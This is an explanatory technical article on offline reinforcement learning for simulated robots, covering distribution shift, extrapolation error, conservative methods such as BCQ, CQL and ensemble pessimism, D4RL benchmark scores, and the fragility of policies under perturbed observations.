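# Offline reinforcement learning: distribution shift, conservatism and robustness to perturbed observations

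## Learning from a fixed dataset and the distribution-shift problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions that collects as much reward as possible. It usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing the result and adjusting its behaviour. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program instead learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions and their outcomes, with no further interaction until training is over.

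The main difficulty is distribution shift, a mismatch between the states and actions in the data and those the learned policy encounters or chooses. Most methods respond with conservatism, either keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) argued that this conservatism can make a policy fragile when sensor errors or an attacker distort its observations. Judging that claim requires understanding how learning from a fixed dataset goes wrong without conservatism.

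### States, actions and Q-values

For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the angle and velocity of each joint and the tilt of the torso. An observation is what the program receives from the sensors. The two are the same in many simulated tasks, but on a real robot a sensor may read 31 degrees when the knee is bent at 30. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) represents this difference with an emission function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

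An action is a set of motor torques. After each action, the robot enters a new state and the program receives a reward, perhaps the distance gained in that step. One such step is called a transition and is written (s, a, r, s′), for state, action, reward and next state. An offline dataset is a collection of transitions, often about a million. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a human operator, a hand-written controller or a half-trained network.

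A policy is a rule that turns a state or observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The aim of learning is a policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100.

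The Q-value is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a given action in a given state and following a policy from then on. If the robot is leaning forward with one foot in the air, swinging that leg ahead might have a Q-value of 80, while locking both knees might have a Q-value of 5 because the robot would soon fall.

Nobody has to watch a whole walk to estimate these numbers, because a Q-value obeys a recursion. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

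target for Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the policy's action in s′

A Bellman backup moves the current estimate of Q(s, a) towards this target. Repeated backups carry information about a fall backwards through the recording, lowering the estimated value of the torque just before the fall, then of the torque before that, and so on. Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this kind, sets a′ to the action with the highest estimated value in s′.

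Torques vary continuously, so a program cannot list all actions and pick the best. Actor-critic methods instead use two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q-values and an actor that serves as the policy. Training alternates between them. The program draws some transitions and moves the critic's estimates towards their targets, then takes the same states and adjusts the actor to produce actions to which the critic assigns higher values. The second step uses the actor's actions, not the recorded ones, as Levine and colleagues warn in their pseudocode. This causes little trouble when the program collects fresh experience as it goes, but with a fixed dataset it causes most of the problems described below.

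### Reasons for learning from a recording

A hospital cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients to find out which treatments fail. But it has records of patients whose physicians chose each test and drug, and these records have the form of transitions. Levine and colleagues consider offline learning perhaps the only workable way to use reinforcement learning in such a setting. For conversational systems, learning through live interaction is expensive because each trial needs a human participant.

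Robotics is a less extreme case because a robot arm can practise. But a robot meant to cook in many different homes would need an enormous amount of practice for every skill. Recorded data lets it reuse old experience for new tasks. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a 2018 system that learned to grasp objects using camera images from about 500,000 logged attempts. They add that some further practice on the robot still improved its performance considerably.

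If the recorded behaviour is good, a learner can simply copy it. Behaviour cloning does this by training a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, ignoring the rewards. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the behaviour policy. One way is to combine parts of different recordings. If some trajectories lead from A to B and others from B to C, a learner that estimates values can go from A to C even though no recorded trajectory does. But to improve on the recorded behaviour, the learner must depart from it, and Levine and colleagues describe the whole problem as answering "what if" questions. The dataset also sets a limit that no algorithm can remove, because the learner may have no way of finding high-reward states if the data contain no trace of them.

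### How overestimates arise and spread

Suppose the data were recorded from a robot that shuffles. In state s′, the behaviour policy always applied a small hip torque, so the data contain no outcome for a large one. A standard actor-critic method then proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a transition (s, a, r, s′) that ends in this state. All four entries come from the recording.
2. To compute the target it needs an action a′ for s′, and it takes this from the current policy. If the policy produces a large hip torque, the pair (s′, a′) has no counterpart in the data. Such an action is out-of-distribution (OOD).
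3. The critic returns a number for the pair anyway, as a neural network does for any input. No backup has ever corrected that number, because backups adjust the critic only at recorded pairs.
4. The actor update searches for actions with high estimated values. Among actions whose estimates are unreliable, it tends to settle on those whose errors happen to be positive.
5. The inflated estimate enters the target for (s, a), which is a recorded pair. An error about an action nobody took has now moved into the value of an action somebody did take. At the next backup it moves one step further back.

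Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting fault "extrapolation error" and traced it to three related causes. ("Off-policy" algorithms can learn from actions chosen by some other policy.) First, the dataset may have no data near the state-action pair in question. Second, when the same action can have several outcomes, a finite dataset misrepresents how often each one occurs, which biases the backup. Third, training weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, so even with plenty of data, the critic may be accurate for the pairs the behaviour policy visited most but inaccurate for those the new policy will visit.

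Step 4 causes harm even when the critic is unbiased. Suppose one recorded action in s′ has a true value of 1, which the critic estimates perfectly. Ten unrecorded actions each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of these ten estimates averages about 1.54, and in about 82% of cases at least one exceeds the recorded action's estimate of 1. The policy then chooses an action with a true value of 0 over one with a true value of 1. The target is also too high on average, because the highest of all eleven estimates averages about 1.59 and the correct value is 1.

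Now let the backups repeat. Take a round excess of 0.5 at every backup, added to the discounted excess already present in the value of the next state. If eₖ is the total after k backups, then

eₖ = 0.5 + 0.99 eₖ₋₁

The total error is 0.5 after one backup, about 4.8 after ten and about 32 after a hundred. It grows towards 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, which is fifty times the value of the good action.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, state the same mechanism in general form. (Bootstrapping is the practice of building a target out of one's own current estimates.) Write ζₖ for the total error of the critic after k rounds and δₖ for the fresh error made in round k. Then

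ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max over a′ of E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states. The maximum is the important part. The error at a recorded pair can be as large as the discounted error at the worst action available in the next state, and for unrecorded actions training never directly reduces that error.

A constant excess is a mild assumption, because the error it produces is bounded. Suppose instead that whenever the value of a recorded pair rises by 1, the network's estimate for the unseen next action rises by 1.02 because of how the network generalises. Each round then multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. Because this factor exceeds one, the error grows without limit, and after a thousand rounds it is more than ten thousand times its original size.

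This would matter little if the program could try the large hip torque and watch the robot fall, as it can in ordinary reinforcement learning. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can even be useful there, because they lead the policy to try unexplored actions and collect the data that corrects them. An offline program can't collect that data, so the error remains.

The problem can also arise without neural networks. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which action 1 earns a reward of 1 in state 0 and everything else earns nothing. The dataset holds two transitions, both optimal: action 1 leads from state 0 to state 1, and action 0 leads back. They apply an older method that values an untried state-action pair by averaging the recorded outcomes of the same action in other states. With only one example of each action, the method assigns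 action 1 the value 1/(1 − γ²) in both states and action 0 the value γ/(1 − γ²) in both. At γ = 0.99 these are about 50.25 and 49.75. The policy therefore chooses action 1 in both states, which is wrong in state 1, even though the data contain only optimal actions. The values stay finite here because the method backs up only recorded actions, a restriction that deep Q-learning lacks.

### The first experiments

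Fujimoto and colleagues tested the idea on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm of the time. They trained one DDPG agent in the usual way, by trial and error, and a second one purely from recorded data. Three versions of the experiment differed in the recording:

- In the "final buffer" version, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions (a standard deviation of 0.5). The second agent then learned from the complete record, which was large and varied.
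- In the "concurrent" version, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing record. Only the first one chose the actions, with milder noise of 0.1.
- In the "imitation" version, a fully trained agent produced a million transitions of expert behaviour, and the second agent learned from those.

Each of the three versions of the experiment used five random seeds and a discount factor of 0.99. An agent's score, measured every 5,000 steps, was its average reward over ten noise-free episodes. In all three versions, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data. The offline agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged, while the other agent's were stable.

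The concurrent version is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data at the same pace, yet the offline agent did worse in every trial. Only the other agent chose the actions that produced the data, so only its mistaken estimates were tested. The imitation result is the most surprising at first, because the offline agent had expert data, which should be the easiest to learn from. It soon drifted towards non-expert actions, whose values it overestimated because an expert's record contains almost nothing about bad actions.

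Kumar and colleagues found the same failure with a different algorithm and a different robot. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner. The returns were negative, while the critic's estimates were enormous and positive. The failure persisted when they enlarged the dataset, which suggests that the cause was not overfitting, the tendency of a network to memorise a small dataset.

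They then compared datasets of a million transitions from a random policy, a mediocre one and a near-optimal one, again with five seeds. An unmodified actor-critic algorithm often did well on the random data and failed on the near-optimal data. The overestimation account predicts this result, because a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random leaves no action out of distribution. If data quality were what mattered, we would expect the opposite. However, random and expert policies also visit different states, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the actions. Fujimoto and colleagues found a similar result on a smaller scale. DDPG learned two toy tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 random steps, which were enough to cover such small problems.

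Both groups worked with continuous torques, so some actions always remained untried. Atari games show whether the problem persists when an agent has only a few joystick moves to choose from. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing algorithms on several of these games, each with data from a single behaviour policy. The algorithms performed worse than both that policy and a Q-learning agent trained online, and the best performers had stable value estimates. Evidently, a small set of actions does not remove the problem when the data are narrow.

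### The D4RL datasets and their scores

These early studies each collected their own data, which made their numbers hard to compare. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published a common set of tasks and recordings, and most work on the robustness of offline policies has used its locomotion part. It covers three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the last of which is the two-legged walker of the running example. For each robot the datasets differ in who did the driving:

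- **Random:** a million transitions from a network with random initial weights, which has learned nothing.
- **Medium:** a million transitions from a policy that SAC had trained only part of the way.
- **Medium-replay:** everything the program recorded on its way to the medium level, from the first stumbles on. In the original release this came to about 100,000 transitions for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 200,000 for Hopper.
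- **Medium-expert:** two million transitions, half of them from an expert and half from a weaker policy.
- **Expert:** transitions from a fully trained policy. Fu and colleagues list this type but leave it out of their main results.

Raw returns differ greatly from robot to robot, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

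The random return is the average over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions, and the expert return comes from a SAC agent trained online. A score of 0 therefore means the policy does as well as random actions, and 100 means it does as well as the expert. Scores can fall outside this range. Behaviour cloning on Hopper's medium-expert data reached a return of 3,621 against the expert's 3,234, for a score of 111.9, and a policy that does worse than random actions gets a negative score.

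Fu and colleagues ran behaviour cloning and SAC on these datasets, with SAC's data collection switched off. Each cell of the table lists the behaviour cloning score first and the offline SAC score second.

| Dataset | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 / 30.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 | 1.6 / 4.1 |
| Medium | 36.1 / −4.3 | 29.0 / 0.8 | 6.6 / 0.9 |
| Medium-replay | 38.4 / −2.4 | 11.8 / 3.5 | 11.3 / 1.9 |
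| Medium-expert | 35.8 / 1.8 | 111.9 / 1.6 | 6.4 / −0.1 |

Offline SAC wins on all three random datasets and loses on all nine others, usually by a wide margin. On Hopper's medium-expert data, half of which comes from an expert, it scores 1.6. The same algorithm trained online defines the score of 100, so the failure comes from training it on a fixed dataset. These results are averages over only three seeds with default settings, so small differences such as 9.8 against 11.3 mean little, but the gaps in the lower rows are too large and consistent to dismiss for that reason.

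The benchmark scores a method by running its finished policy in the simulator. A researcher who tries twenty settings and reports the best one has used interaction with the environment to choose it, which a hospital could not do. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed tuning methods on some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, and reporting results on others, such as Hopper.

The D4RL benchmark has aged, but people still use it. *Minari* (2026), a public collection of 338 reinforcement learning datasets, includes 31 under the D4RL name. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests on the medium and medium-expert data for the same three robots.

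### Three different shifts

"Distribution shift" covers at least three problems in this field.

The problem discussed so far arises during training, before the robot takes any action. Unseen actions enter the backup and cause errors in the critic, which then degrade the policy.

A new policy can also meet unfamiliar states during deployment, because it behaves differently from the old one and so ends up in different places. The walker takes a slightly longer stride than any in the data, lands at an angle nobody recorded, and has to act there. This happens even to a policy trained without a critic. Levine and colleagues illustrate it with a result about pure imitation, in which the learner sees the optimal action for every recorded state and errs with a small probability ε on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes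 grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states unlike those in the data, where ε no longer applies and the mistakes continue until the end. If the learner may visit new states and ask for the right action there, the guarantee grows only with Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, the second guarantee allows about one mistake per episode, while the first allows a thousand, or one at every step. These are worst cases, and a robot that tends to recover its balance will do far better.

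The claim about fragility concerns the shift caused by distorted observations during deployment. The robot is in an ordinary state, but a faulty sensor or an attacker alters the numbers that reach the policy. This changes the relation between state and observation, which Levine and colleagues call the emission function, while the true state stays the same.

Keeping a policy close to the recorded actions also helps somewhat with unfamiliar states. The policy's actions determine where the robot goes, so a policy that stays close to the recorded actions tends to stay near the recorded states too. This does not prevent sensor faults, which occur whatever the policy does.

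There is also a more basic reason why the protection may not carry over. Methods that guard against unseen actions constrain which action goes with each recorded state, but they can do this perfectly without limiting how fast the action changes between neighbouring states. Suppose the data contain two states that differ only in one joint reading, 0.00 in the first and 0.10 in the second, and that the behaviour policy applied a torque of +0.8 in the first and −0.8 in the second. A policy that reproduces both takes only actions found in the data. Yet if the robot is in the first state and the sensor reads 0.10, the policy applies −0.8, which the data support for the observed state but which pushes in the wrong direction for the robot's actual state. If the distorted reading matches no recorded state, the policy's output depends on how the network interpolates, which training may not have controlled.

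Yang and colleagues trained Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a well-known method that lowers the estimated value of unseen actions, on the Walker2d medium data. They then shifted the policy's observations in whatever direction changed its actions most. The shifts were small, at most 0.15 in any coordinate of the normalised observation, but the policy's performance dropped significantly, and the critic's estimates moved away from their undistorted values as the shifts grew. A method designed for unseen actions can therefore still be vulnerable to distorted observations. The test doesn't show whether CQL's conservatism caused this vulnerability, because it compared CQL with a smoothed version of CQL, not with a critic that had no conservatism.

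## Conservatism in action selection and value estimation

Conservative methods can change how the policy chooses actions or how the critic estimates their value. Policy constraints use a hard rule or a penalty to keep the chosen actions close to those in the data. Value pessimism lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions or states, and the policy then chooses the actions with the highest adjusted estimates.

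The shuffling robot's data contain only small hip torques. Its critic might value a small torque at 60 and, wrongly, a large one at 90. A policy constraint can leave the 90 unchanged because it prevents the policy from choosing the large torque. Value pessimism lets the policy choose any torque but lowers the estimate for the large one to, say, 40. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, divide the field the same way and add that the two groups can overlap.

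### Policy constraints: BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which limits the actions the policy may choose, in their 2018 paper on extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative network on the dataset to produce, for any given state, actions like those the behaviour policy took there. To choose an action, the program samples a handful of these candidates, adjusts each one slightly with another network, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. It chooses the next action a′ in the Bellman target the same way. If the generator produces only small hip torques in state s′, the program never uses the mistaken 90 in a backup.

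The number of candidates and the size of the adjustment determine how cautious the method is. One candidate with no adjustment amounts to imitating the data, while a very large number of candidates with generous adjustments comes close to ordinary Q-learning. The protection also depends on the quality of the generator, because if it occasionally produces an implausible torque, the search for the highest value will tend to select it.

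TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, has no generator. It takes TD3, a successor of the DDPG algorithm, and adds a behaviour-cloning term to the actor's objective. For each recorded pair (s, a), the actor maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where π(s) is the policy's action. The weight λ is a constant divided by the average size of the critic's estimates, so the balance between the two terms does not depend on whether returns run to ten or ten thousand.

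If the recorded torque is 0.2 and λQ rises by 0.3 per unit of torque, the objective is 0.3π − (π − 0.2)², which peaks at π = 0.35. The policy's torque differs from the recorded torque by half the slope of λQ, so a large enough error in the critic can still pull the policy away from the data.

Minimising squared distance to the recorded actions can also favour an action that is absent from the dataset. If the behaviour policy applied torques of +0.8 and −0.8 equally often in the same state, the average squared distance is smallest at 0. BCQ's generator can produce both recorded torques instead.

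Implicit Q-learning (IQL), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, never evaluates the critic on an unrecorded action during training. An ordinary target needs Q(s′, a′) for an action that the policy has just produced. IQL replaces this with V(s′), the output of a separate network that learns only from recorded pairs. If V were the average value of the recorded actions, IQL would be evaluating the behaviour policy and could not improve on it. IQL therefore fits V with an asymmetric squared loss, which weights the squared error by τ where a recorded action's value lies above V and by 1 − τ where it lies below.

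Suppose a state has two equally frequent recorded actions, with Q-values of 0 and 10. With τ = 0.5, V settles at their average, 5. With τ = 0.9, V settles at 9, where 0.9 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × V. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose Q-values exceed V.

In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) classify BCQ and TD3+BC as policy constraints and describe IQL as regularising the value update. However, IQL does not lower any value estimates, and its policy only copies recorded actions, so its effect on behaviour is closer to that of a policy constraint. None of the three methods controls what the policy does in states that are missing from the data.

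### The objective of Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) changes the critic and leaves the actor without any constraint. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

α · E[ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a_data) − target)² ]

where E averages over the recorded transitions and a_data is the recorded action. The squared term is the ordinary Bellman error. The bracket in front of it is the penalty, and α sets its strength. Its first part sums over all possible actions and acts as a smooth stand-in for the highest Q-value in the state. With continuous torques, the program estimates it from a sample of actions.

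Consider a state with three possible actions, all valued at 2, of which the data contain only the first. The derivative of log Σ exp Q with respect to one action's value is that action's share, exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q, which here is 1/3 for each. The recorded action also appears with a minus sign in the penalty, which subtracts 1 from its derivative. The gradient is therefore

(1/3 − 1, 1/3, 1/3) = (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3)

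Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the value of the recorded action and lowers the values of the other two. A step of 0.3 changes the values from (2, 2, 2) to (2.2, 1.9, 1.9).

The downward pressure is strongest on the most inflated estimates. If the values had been (2, 5, 2), the second action's share would have been about 0.91 and the third's about 0.05. Gradient descent would then have lowered the second action's value about 20 times as fast as the third's, without requiring information about which estimate was wrong.

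The Bellman error soon counters the upward push on the recorded action's value by pulling the estimate back towards the target. No such force acts on the unrecorded actions, so in a table with a separate entry for each action, their values would keep falling indefinitely, though ever more slowly as their shares shrink. A neural network uses the same weights for all actions, so lowering one estimate changes others.

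### The lower bound and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues wanted more than a downward push. They prove that, under certain conditions, the value that the critic assigns to the policy is at most the policy's true value. The argument starts from a simpler version of the penalty, in which the program lowers the values of actions drawn from the policy itself and raises those of recorded actions. If the backup contains no sampling error, each round shifts the estimate for an action by

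−α ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking the action and β(a|s) is its frequency in the data. Suppose the data contain three actions with frequencies 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The common action then gains 0.75α, the policy's favourite loses 6α, and the remaining action stays where it was. Weighted by the policy's own probabilities, the net change is −4.05α. A policy that stayed closer to the data, with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, would lose only 0.0625α.

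This average loss is never negative and is zero only if the policy matches the data exactly. Repeated backups accumulate the loss over future steps. If the loss were the same in every state and γ were 0.99, the policy's estimated value would be 405α too low in the first case and about 6α too low in the second.

The bound applies only to this average over the policy's choices. The common action gained value in the example, so its estimate may well exceed the true value. Kumar and colleagues accept this deliberately. If the program only lowered values, the estimate for every action would be a lower bound, but the estimates would be further below the true values than necessary.

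The conditions matter for anyone who wants to rely on the result:

- The strength α must be large enough to outweigh sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded visits. Even then the bound holds only with high probability.
- Every action must have some probability in the data at each recorded state. Kumar and colleagues make this assumption to simplify the proof, but it excludes the completely untried action, which is the case that motivates the method.
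- The main proof treats the critic as a table. Separate results extend it to linear critics and to an idealised model of neural networks.
- The practical penalty uses the critic's own preferences instead of the policy's, so the policy must follow the critic closely. Kumar and colleagues gave the actor a learning rate of 0.00003, well below the critic's, for this reason.
- The inequality holds at states in the dataset, and it does not cover the states in between.

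Kumar and colleagues also show that CQL's penalty on the critic acts like a constraint that keeps the policy close to the data. The best policy under the simpler penalty maximises return in a model built from the recorded transitions, minus α/(1 − γ) times the average divergence that came to 4.05 in the example. For a large enough α, CQL also exaggerates how much better the recorded actions are than the ones the critic would otherwise favour, which matters for the fragility argument later.

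In the original experiments, which averaged four seeds on D4RL, CQL scored 79.2 on Walker2d's medium data, far above offline SAC and behaviour cloning, but BRAC-v, a policy-constraint method, scored slightly higher at 81.3. CQL did much better than the other methods on mixtures of random and expert data, scoring 110.5 on Hopper's mixture, where none of the five others exceeded 11.1. Kumar and colleagues point out that most constraint methods, unlike CQL, first have to model the behaviour policy, which is hard when the data come from several sources.

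They also compared the critic's predicted values with the policies' actual returns on three tasks. CQL's predictions were below the actual returns on all three, while a policy-constraint method and several critic ensembles tended to overestimate them.

### Pessimism from disagreeing critics

CQL penalises actions that are absent from the data. An alternative is to measure how uncertain the value estimate is by training several critics on the same transitions, each starting from different random weights. Training makes their estimates agree for familiar actions, but the estimates can still differ for unfamiliar ones, so the size of the disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty.

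SAC-N, which An, Moon and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies this idea to soft actor-critic by taking the lowest estimate. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random behaviour, the target for each of N critics is

r + γ min over j of Qⱼ(s′, a′)

The actor likewise maximises the lowest of the N estimates. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lowest of two estimates is on average 0.56σ below the true value, the lowest of ten 1.54σ and the lowest of a hundred 2.51σ. With ten critics, using the lowest estimate therefore reduces the value of a small hip torque by about 0.8 if σ is 0.5, and that of the large torque by about 31 if σ is 20. In the earlier example, this would bring the large torque's mistaken estimate of 90 below the small torque's 60.

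The method is compute-intensive because doubling the margin that ten critics provide would take more than 500 critics. Real critics also share their data and architecture, so their errors are not independent. If the ten critics have 90% of their error variance in common, the margin shrinks from 1.54σ to 0.49σ, and taking the minimum does not correct the shared part of the error.

EDAC, from the same paper, makes the critics' estimates differ more instead of adding more critics. It adds a term to their loss that grows when their gradients with respect to the action point in the same direction. Suppose two critics both assign a value of 60 to a recorded torque of 0.2. If both estimates rise by 50 per unit of torque, the lower estimate at a torque of 0.4 is 70, and the actor moves there. If one rises and the other falls at that rate, the lower estimate is 50 at both 0.0 and 0.4, so the recorded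 torque is the best choice. The added term only affects how the estimates change with the action and does not limit how they change with the state.

Pessimistic Bootstrapping for offline RL (PBRL), by Bai and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation. Yang and colleagues, who later used the same ingredient in RORL, give its target as

r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − λ u(s′, a′) ]

where u is the standard deviation across the critics. Suppose five critics value an action at 70, 78, 80, 82 and 90. Their standard deviation is about 6.4, so with λ = 1 the critic that estimated 90 uses about 83.6 in its target, while SAC-N would have given all five critics 70. The parameter λ lets a user set the degree of pessimism without changing the number of critics.

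A penalty in the target corrects value estimates only for state-action pairs in the dataset, so PBRL also trains on pairs outside it. It takes a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and moves each critic's estimate towards its current value minus λu, where u measures the critics' disagreement. PBRL holds this target fixed during each update, so the estimate keeps falling as long as the critics disagree. It applies this penalty only at recorded states, not at the other states that a distorted observation might suggest.

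In 2020 Kumar and colleagues doubted that uncertainty estimates could be accurate enough for offline learning, since earlier attempts had generally performed poorly. Later scores are evidence against this doubt. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores across the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets of 76.0 for the uncertainty-based EDAC and 61.6 for CQL.

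### What pessimism guarantees

Jin and colleagues give the most general argument for value pessimism. They study tasks that last H steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, and an algorithm they call pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each step, the algorithm uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and keeps the result within the range of possible returns. It then chooses the action with the highest resulting value in each state.

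The penalty has to be an uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimate before the penalty differs from the true backup by at most Γ(s, a), for every state, action and step at once. Under that condition the loss, which is the optimal policy's expected return minus the learned policy's, satisfies

loss ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_{π*}[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

with the same probability. The sum runs over the H steps, and the average E runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy π* encounters.

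The factor of 2 comes from ι, the true backup minus the penalised estimate. The raw estimate is off by at most Γ in either direction, and the algorithm subtracts another Γ, so ι lies between 0 and 2Γ. Jin and colleagues show that the loss equals the sum of ι along the optimal policy's path, minus the sum of ι along the learned policy's path, plus an optimisation error. The optimisation error cannot be positive if the policy takes the highest-valued action. Since ι is never negative, subtracting its sum along the learned policy's path can only reduce the loss. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ per step along the optimal path.

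Without the penalty, ι could be as low as −Γ, and subtracting a negative ι would increase the loss. The learned policy would make this worse by favoring the places where its estimates are most inflated. Jin and colleagues call this effect "spurious correlation" and show that it arises even when there is only one decision to make.

Suppose a program must choose one of 101 slot machines, each of which pays 1 or 0. Machine A pays 60% of the time, and the data contain 10,000 plays of it. The other hundred pay 40% of the time, and the data contain four plays of each. Each of these hundred machines has an 18% chance of having paid on at least three of its four plays, so at least one of them almost certainly has a higher recorded average than A, and a program that picks the machine with the highest recorded average will then choose a worse machine than A.

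A standard confidence margin that holds for all 101 machines together with probability 95% is about 0.02 for A and 1.02 for the others. Subtracting these margins from the estimates leaves about 0.58 for A and no more than zero for any other machine, so the program chooses A. The bound on the loss is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, and it does not depend on how little data there is for the other hundred machines. If the best machine had been one with four recorded plays, the bound would have been above 2, which is useless when no play can pay more than 1.

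With pessimism, the data only need to cover the optimal policy's path. They need not include every action, or enough about the bad ones to prove that they are bad. A dataset of competent walking can support a good walking policy even if it contains no falls. But if the best gait uses torques missing from the data, a pessimistic algorithm cannot find it. For environments with a certain linear structure, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the suboptimality bound for pessimism by more than factors that depend on the dimension and the length of the task.

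The theorem holds however the actions in the data were chosen, even adversarially, but the recorded rewards and next states must come from the environment in which the policy will act. Proving that a penalty is large enough is also much harder for neural networks than for multi-armed bandits. Yang and colleagues note that PBRL's standard deviation is a large enough penalty in the linear setting, but there is no guarantee that the disagreement between a few neural networks is as large as their error.

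More importantly for robustness, the guarantee assumes correct observations. The loss in the theorem belongs to a policy that reads the true state s and takes the best action for s. Suppose a faulty sensor reports ŝ instead. The robot then takes the action π(ŝ) while it is really in s. Repeating the derivation for this case adds a further term to the bound:

Σₕ E[ Q̂ₕ(s, π(s)) − Q̂ₕ(s, π(ŝ)) ]

Here Q̂ is the penalised estimate, and the average is over the states that the robot visits with its faulty sensor. The extra term is the estimated value that the robot loses at each step by choosing its action from the wrong reading. It was absent before because π(s) is by definition the highest-valued action in s. The penalty Γ measures how uncertain the data leave the consequences of actions, so more data could bring Γ close to zero without reducing the extra term.

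### Adaptation as an alternative

Pessimism has a drawback even with perfect sensors, because the agent treats an untried action much like one known to be bad. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The data contain many plays of machine 0, which pays half the time, and none of machine 1. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the trained agent plays machine 0 in all 100 rounds, whatever machine 1 would have paid.

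An agent could instead try machine 1 ten times and then stay with whichever machine looks better. If machine 1 pays 90% of the time, this agent collects about 90, which is 40 more than the pessimist. If machine 1 pays 10% of the time, it collects about 46, which is 4 less than the pessimist. The agent must remember earlier rounds to do this, so a policy that depends only on the current state cannot use this strategy.

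A finite dataset is compatible with many possible environments, so Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, propose maximising the average return over these environments, weighted by how plausible each one is given the data. The best policy for this objective generally adapts during deployment, because each observation gives the agent information about which environment it is in. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues also show that pessimistic policies that depend only on the current state can do arbitrarily badly on this objective.

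This does not contradict Jin and colleagues, who measure the loss in a single true environment and consider only policies based on the current state alone. Much of the disagreement is about what to optimise. Someone who wants the best average over the plausible environments should be willing to try machine 1, whereas someone who must guard against the worst plausible environment should not.

### Learning without explicit pessimism

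Until recently the adaptive approach had little success outside small examples. Once a program stops penalising unfamiliar actions, the overestimates return. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, controls them without this penalty. It trains 100 world models, which are networks that predict the reward and the next state, and then trains the policy inside them. Each imagined trajectory stays within a single model, so the environment may differ slightly from one trajectory to the next. The policy has a memory, which it can use to infer which environment it is in.

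The length of these trajectories protects against overestimates. After H imagined steps, the target for a Q-value is the sum of the discounted predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the critic's estimate for the state where the trajectory stops. If that estimate is too high by 50 and γ is 0.99, the error adds 47.5 to the target after five imagined steps, 18.3 after a hundred and 0.3 after five hundred.

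A world model's errors also accumulate over long trajectories. NEUBAY normalises the activations inside each model to keep its predictions from diverging, and ends a trajectory as soon as the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Its imagined trajectories often last between 64 and 512 steps.

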